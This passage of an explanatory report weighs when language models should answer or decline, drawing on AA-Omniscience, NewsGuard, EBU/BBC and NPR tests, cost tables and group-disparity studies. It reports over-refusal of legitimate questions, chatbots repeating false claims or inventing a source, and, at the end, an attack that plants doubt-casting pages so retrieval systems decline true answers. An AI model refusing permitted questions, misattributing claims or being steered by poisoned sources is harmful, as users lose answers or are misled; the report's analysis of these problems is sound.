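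Claude Opus 5, by contrast, answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. But its index score rose by 7. These changes mean about 10 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones per 100 questions for any plausible index score (the table assumes 34). More than three quarters of the additional answers were right, so they were worth giving at any penalty below about 3, even though the model looks worse by hallucination rate alone.

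Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers per 100 questions than Fable 5 and 1.8 more wrong ones, according to the rates in a report by Artificial Analysis (2026). The additional answers were right half the time, which is the break-even point at a penalty of 1, and the two models' index scores were level. Anthropic would have gotten this result by only lowering the threshold slightly, but a small gain in knowledge could produce it too.

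Only one newer model in these four cases clearly passes the test. The two Claude models answered more often and the newer Gemini less often, but neither change shows whether the curve improved. Comparisons over longer intervals are clearer. Gemini 4 Carbon gave more right answers than Gemini 3 Pro and about an eighth as many wrong ones, on a question set with the easy questions removed.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, ranks first on the Intelligence Index with a score of 65. AA-Omniscience contributes only 15% of that index, and the rest measures abilities such as coding and office work, so the ranking does not show whether Fable 5.2 has a better tradeoff than Fable 5.1.

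### Size in open-weight models

Companies such as Google and Anthropic rarely disclose how large their models are, so comparisons by size depend on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models were clearly more accurate on AA-Omniscience but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

The first finding alone improves the tradeoff at full coverage. If a small model gets 20% of questions right and a large one 40%, selective risk falls from 80% to 60%. This gap stays the same at every level of coverage if neither model can rank its answers, and it can be much larger if both rank them well, because the large model has twice as many right answers to put first.

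The second finding mostly reflects differences in how readily models answer when they are unsure. In August 2026, the model with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards. At that rate, it gave at most one wrong answer per 100 questions, so it must have declined or only partly answered nearly everything it did not know. A model does not need to be large to achieve a low hallucination rate, since declining every question would give a rate of zero.

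Command A+, a model from Cohere, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, about 14%. This is close to Gemini 4 Carbon's 11%, but Command A+'s answers are less reliable. If it answers 10% of the questions correctly, it gives 10 right answers and about 13 wrong ones per 100 questions, so about 56% of its answers are wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's. The difference comes from accuracy, which the hallucination rate leaves out.

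Some small models still do better than their size would suggest. Jackson and colleagues report that two of Nvidia's Nemotron models, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, scored higher on the index than models of similar or larger size. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, outscored newer models with stronger general abilities, such as Kimi K2 Thinking. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, a model that declines questions it would get wrong can outscore one that gets more questions right but guesses on the rest.

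The claim by Kadavath and colleagues that larger models rank their answers better therefore still lacks a good test on current models. AA-Omniscience gives one operating point per model and no ranking of the model's answers. The studies that include such rankings mostly cover small models, and among the four models Cacioli tested, accuracy was not consistently related to ranking quality. Size is also unlikely to explain why GPT-5 ranked its SimpleQA answers so much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did in tests by Wu and colleagues.

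Large models also recognise more names, which may partly offset the advantage of their greater knowledge. Anthropic described a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that suppresses the model's tendency to decline when it recognises a name. A small model that has never encountered an obscure court case may decline to answer, while a larger one may recognise the case and give the wrong year. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

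### Changes in the questions and the grading

Comparisons over time also have to account for changes in how the test is graded. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the first results in November 2025. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis switched graders from a later Gemini model to GPT-5.6 Luna and described the effect on its overall index as small (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The effect on a single hallucination rate could be larger. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had a rate of 55%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. In September, Artificial Analysis gave the same model a rate of 63.6%. Combined with the index scores, these rates imply that wrong answers per 100 questions barely changed, from about 21 to 22, while right answers rose from about 61 to 65, probably because the new grader accepted some answers that the old one had marked as partly correct. The rate's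 denominator counts only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. With fewer of those, the rate rose by almost 9 points even though the number of wrong answers was about the same.

Chance variation is a smaller problem. With 3,000 questions, an accuracy of 68% has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so a lead of one or two points could be due to chance. The difference between Fable 5.1 and Carbon in the number of wrong answers is far too large for that. Ignoring partly correct answers also has little effect. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the first version's questions, and its accuracy and hallucination rate account for 91.0%, so about 2.4% of its responses were partly correct.

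The published scores for Anthropic's newest models include some answers from an older Claude model, because a safety system passes some requests to it. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions. The older model may therefore have given some of the wrong answers, or declined questions that Fable 5 would have answered.

A model's overall score can also hide large differences between subjects. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A hospital choosing by overall score would therefore not have picked the model with the highest health index. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so the results provide little evidence about performance in other languages.

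The test's largest gap is that it runs each model with only one instruction. Kalai and colleagues showed that models change how often they answer when the question states the penalty for a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis could trace part of each model's tradeoff curve by repeating the test with stated penalties of, say, 1, 3 and 9. That would show whether Fable 5.1 can match Carbon's low error rate when asked to be careful, and whether Carbon can match Fable 5.1's coverage when wrong answers carry no penalty.

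### Errors on easy questions

Declining to answer is most obviously useful on hard questions, but models also make mistakes on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the models they tested made errors at every level of difficulty, so users can't rely on checking only the answers to hard questions.

A low error rate also limits what declining can achieve. Suppose a model is right on 97% of easy questions, and its confidence score has an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range that Yona and colleagues reported. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, withholding half of the 3 errors per 100 questions would lose about 7 right answers, or nearly 5 for each error avoided. If the model were instead wrong on 40% of questions, withholding half of the errors would avoid 20 errors and lose only about 4 right answers. As models improve, declining loses more right answers for each error it avoids,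 unless the ranking improves as well.

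## What does a declined question cost, and who bears the cost?

Every declined question can score zero on a test, but how much the user loses depends on what happens next. A colleague may take over, or the user may search elsewhere or go without an answer.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that, per 100 questions, a cautious system gives 48 right answers and 2 wrong ones and declines 50, while a bolder system gives 68 right answers and 22 wrong ones and declines 10. (These are the figures for Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 in the earlier table.) Let $C_E$ be the cost of an error and $C_D$ the cost of a declined question, both compared with getting a right answer at once. The total costs are

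$$\text{cautious: } 2C_E+50C_D,\qquad \text{bolder: } 22C_E+10C_D$$

The bolder system declines 40 fewer questions but makes 20 more errors, so it is better only if an error does less than twice as much harm as a declined question. The table applies this rule to three invented cases, with harm measured in minutes.

| After the system declines | Cost of a declined question | Cost of an error | Cautious system | Bolder system |
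|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague answers | 5 | 30 | 310 | 710 |
| The user searches elsewhere | 20 | 30 | 1,060 | 860 |
| The user goes without | 60 | 90 | 3,180 | 2,580 |

In the last row, having no answer is as bad as losing an hour. A wrong answer is worse, because the user still lacks the right one and has also been misled. The system that answers more questions is better here as long as the added harm of being misled is less than the harm of having no answer. That may be true for a question about a film, but probably not for one about a drug dose.

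Under Chow's rule, the system should decline when its chance of being wrong exceeds $C_D/C_E$. This threshold is 17% if a colleague answers and 67% in the other two cases.

A user who searches elsewhere may find a wrong answer there, and the time lost to a declined question should include that risk. The 20 minutes in the table might consist of 14 minutes of searching and a one-in-five chance of an error that wastes 30 minutes. For political questions, searching the internet seems to work about as well as asking a chatbot. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that the two methods increased belief in true information, and reduced belief in false information, to the same extent. A user who has to search instead would then learn about as much, but spend more time doing it.

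The burden of each declined question can also grow as a system declines more of them. A colleague who spends five minutes on each question needs 50 minutes to answer the 10 that the bolder system declines, and more than four hours to answer the 50 that the cautious system declines. If the staff have time for only 20 of those 50, the other 30 users have to wait or go without an answer.

An employer that runs a system for its own staff bears the consequences of both errors and declined questions. With a public chatbot, the user bears much of the harm from an error. The British consumer group Which? found that Copilot wrongly told people they were always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight, and that ChatGPT wrongly said travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Schengen states. A traveller who believes the insurance claim may buy a policy without needing one, and the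 chatbot's developer may never hear about it. But a user who gets no answer may switch to a competitor, so developers have a reason to set a lower threshold for answering than their users would choose.

### News chatbots that stopped declining

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has tested how chatbots respond to false claims in the news, using ten claims in each round. According to Euronews (2025), testers put each claim to a chatbot in a neutral prompt, a leading prompt that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt that tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards. They classify each response as repeating the claim, debunking it or not answering.

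NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. The table adds two rounds in between, each covering 11 chatbots, from NewsGuard (2025) for June and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last two columns can be calculated from the others, though NewsGuard also reports the debunks for June and July.

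| Round | Repeated the claim | No response | Debunked it | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Over the year, the chatbots gave 31 fewer non-responses, 17 more false answers and 14 more correct answers per 100 prompts. By the same calculation as before, the change was an improvement only if a false answer is less than about 1.8 times as bad as a non-response. A false answer about the news is probably worse than that, because it can spread to other people. NewsGuard also publishes a broader "fail rate" that counts non-responses and false claims equally. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges that the chatbots improved by that measure, with the rate falling from 49% to 35%.

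NewsGuard attributes the increase in false answers to a "structural tradeoff" in which chatbots gained web search and stopped declining questions. Fewer non-responses could explain the whole increase only if 17 of the 31 additional answers per 100 questions were false. That is an error rate of 55%, about twice the rate among the answers the chatbots were already giving. If the additional answers had been no worse than those, the share of questions answered falsely would have risen only from 18% to 26%.

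The declined prompts may have been harder than the rest, but declining less can't explain why Perplexity's error rate rose. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024, so it had declined none, and that it repeated false claims in 47% of cases a year later. Perplexity alone accounts for more than a quarter of the rise in the average. Web search is a likelier cause, because it exposes a chatbot to pages that repeat the claim. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers added web search and made chatbots decline fewer prompts in the same year, and that both changes also made the chatbots more useful for some prompts.

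The claims differ from round to round, which makes single months hard to compare. False answers and non-responses both fell between June and July 2025, and NewsGuard suggested this was because July had fewer fast-moving news events. In August the rate of false answers rose by 15 percentage points, almost as much as it rose over the whole year. Each round has only ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeats as fact can raise the average by up to 10 points.

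The rates also don't apply to ordinary questions about the news, because every prompt concerns a falsehood and a third are malicious. NewsGuard has a commercial interest too, since it sells similar testing to AI companies and describes a chatbot that avoids such prompts as "an incomplete product".

### Ordinary questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants on 30 questions that people had typed into search engines. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 responses without knowing which assistant had written them.

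At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of responses. The most common was poor sourcing, such as a link to a page that did not support the claim, so the 45% is not an error rate. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of responses. One Copilot answer named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters wrote themselves. The EBU and BBC connect this with NewsGuard's result and argue that assistants become less accurate when they try to answer everything. But their own comparison over time suggests the opposite. Between the BBC's first round in December 2024 and this one, refusals of the BBC's questions fell from 13 to 1, and the share of responses with a significant problem also fell, from 51% to 37%. Gemini, which made 12 of the 13 refusals in the first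 round, made none in the second, and its rate of significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%.

This looks like a better risk–coverage curve, but the two rounds differ in other ways. The first used paid versions of some assistants. The organisers of the second had to choose questions further in advance, so that round probably included fewer developing stories, which are hard for assistants. The overall fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance.

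The study's design may have affected the ratings. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which few users would do, and the journalists worked for organisations that compete with assistants for readers. But news organisations can also lose trust because of an assistant's mistakes. In a separate BBC survey, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

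### Tests in 2026

In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), 11 chatbots still repeated false claims in more than 28% of responses. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. In July, testers asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each narrative, without any malicious prompts. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time.

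NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood, and search engines failed more often than the chatbots. For questions like these, a user whose chatbot declines may therefore find something worse with a search engine.

The summaries that search engines show above their links failed more often than the links did. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those summaries failed to debunk the claim, so its error rate was high despite its low coverage. After NPR shared the failures with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for those questions. Users lose little when a search engine shows no summary, because the ordinary links are still on the page.

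Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. NPR did count a response as a failure if it mixed correct and misleading statements.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a benchmark with a broader range of questions. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It judges answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. In the first phase, staff marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

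Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about the sensitive civic topics. But some answers presented outdated information as current, and others gave a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. With 22 questions, the benchmark is better for finding types of error than for measuring how common they are. In a separate set of examples, Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots gave false information about fake content and false claims even after Full Fact had published articles about them.

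Which chatbot makes fewer errors can depend on the test. In NewsGuard's August 2025 round, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of cases and ChatGPT in 40%. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in 41% of Claude's responses and 9% of ChatGPT's. Forum AI's test used more than 3,100 questions on many news topics, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The chatbots had changed between the two tests, and Forum AI counted any wrong date or number, while NewsGuard counted only the repetition of a particular false claim.

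None of these studies can show that answering more questions caused more errors, because the models, their access to the web and the questions all changed at the same time. Also, not every non-response reflected uncertainty. In *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks*, Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen (2024) put 100 election questions to three chatbots before the British election of July 2024. Gemini often declined to answer, while ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity generally answered. A chatbot that avoids a whole subject also withholds high-confidence answers, so lifting that restriction is different from lowering a confidence threshold. To isolate the effect of declining, a tester would have to put the same questions to the same model on the same day, with and without an instruction to decline when unsure.

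### Do users notice errors?

The break-even calculation assumes that an error harms every user equally. A user who notices that an answer is wrong loses only a little more than one whose question the system declined, namely the time spent reading it, but a user who believes the answer may act on it.

Many users seem likely to believe a wrong answer. In the BBC's survey, just over a third of British adults said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Checking the links doesn't always help. NPR cites a study of Google's AI summaries in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims.

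The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, found that people follow incorrect advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or consider the system's judgement better than their own, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. Zhou and colleagues had similarly found that human checkers often accepted wrong answers to hard questions.

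It is less clear whether users prefer a system that always answers. Reeves's title suggests that they tolerate unreliable answers, but they could tolerate errors and still prefer to be told "I don't know". The surveys asked about trust and habits, and did not ask people to choose between a system that answers more questions and one that declines more, with known error rates for both. People who don't notice errors would probably choose the system that answers more, since they would see its extra answers but not its extra mistakes.

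### When declining widens the gap between groups

An average can also hide which users get the wrong answers. Suppose a system gets 80 questions from one group of users and 20 from another, and its operator adds a confidence threshold.

| Group | Questions | Wrong if it answers all | Selective risk | Answered with threshold | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 80 | 8 | 10% | 60 | 3 | 5% |
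| Smaller | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Both | 100 | 16 | 16% | 70 | 7 | 10% |

The overall error rate falls from 16% to 10%, but only the larger group gets more reliable answers. The system declines half of the smaller group's questions, and the answers it still gives that group are wrong as often as before. The gap between the two groups' error rates grows from 30 to 35 percentage points.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in five image and text datasets. They chose tasks in which models learn a misleading shortcut. One task is to detect fluid around the lung in a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and then miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

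Average accuracy rose on all five tasks as the models declined more often. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group. But the worst-off group's accuracy fell on a test of identifying hair colour in photographs, because the model was more often wrong about that group when it was more confident.

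To explain why declining questions can help one group and hurt another, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin, which equals the confidence if the prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. If a group's margins follow a bell curve, declining helps when the model is right about that group more than half the time and hurts when it is right less than half the time. For example, if the model answers only when its confidence is at least one standard deviation of the group's margins, accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 70% to 83% in one group and falls from 40% to 32% in another. Most of the second group's margins are negative, so the model's most confident predictions about that group are mostly wrong.

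Jones and colleagues then trained models to be about equally accurate for every group when they answered everything. Allowing these models to decline helped every group. This training requires knowing each training example's group, which developers often don't. The experiments used classifiers rather than chatbots, but a question-answering system could have the same problem wherever its confidence is less reliable for some users. Holding every group to the same error rate shifts the burden from wrong answers to declined questions. On Grimbly's exam questions, for example, the models then had to decline most questions in the African languages.

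### Between answering and declining

An unsure system can sometimes give a less specific answer. In the earlier example of a composer's birthplace, six of the model's ten answers were Vienna, and nine, including those six, were cities in Austria. Suppose these shares match the real probabilities. Suppose also that the right city earns 1 point, the right country earns half a point and a wrong answer loses 3. Answering "Vienna" then loses 0.6 points on average, declining earns nothing and answering "Austria" earns 0.15. If the right country earned less than a third of a point, declining would be better.

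Another option is to answer and state the doubt, which works only if the user sees it in time. NPR's testers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. ChatGPT did better when asked how many people had signed a petition in Taiwan. It warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, which gave the reader a specific reason to distrust them.

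A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study lists two faults: refusing to answer legitimate news questions and sounding over-confident. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation when "we don't know" would have been accurate.

If the right answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned, the system can ask. Full Fact's finding about the parts of the UK suggests where this would help. Suppose 85 of every 100 people who ask about a rule live in England and the rule differs elsewhere. A system that always gives the English rule misleads the other 15, who live in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Asking everyone where they live would prevent those errors but add 100 short exchanges, so it is worthwhile if one error does more harm than about seven extra exchanges. Listing the rule for each part of the UK would also prevent the errors but make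 the answer longer.

Referral to a person suits cases where errors are serious and specialists are available, as in medicine. But the specialist sees only the cases the system declines. If a model is wrongly confident that an X-ray without a chest tube shows no fluid, it does not refer the patient, so the specialist's skill makes no difference. An operator can find such errors only by having people also check a sample of the confident answers.

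### Making a system decline on purpose

Attackers can exploit a system that declines when its evidence is weak or contradictory. Someone who wants to suppress a true answer could publish documents that cast doubt on it, and a retrieval system that finds them may decline even though its reliable sources agree. This may be easier than making the system repeat a falsehood.

Raising the threshold protects against planted falsehoods but makes this attack easier, because it takes less doubt to block an answer. A better defence is to weigh sources by their reliability, so that many poor pages can't outweigh one good one. NewsGuard's July 2025 round suggests that chatbots were bad at this, since some gave hoax sites the same weight as authoritative fact-checks and seemed to treat frequent repetition as a sign of truth. When an attack succeeds, users have to go without the answer or search for it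 among the same planted pages.
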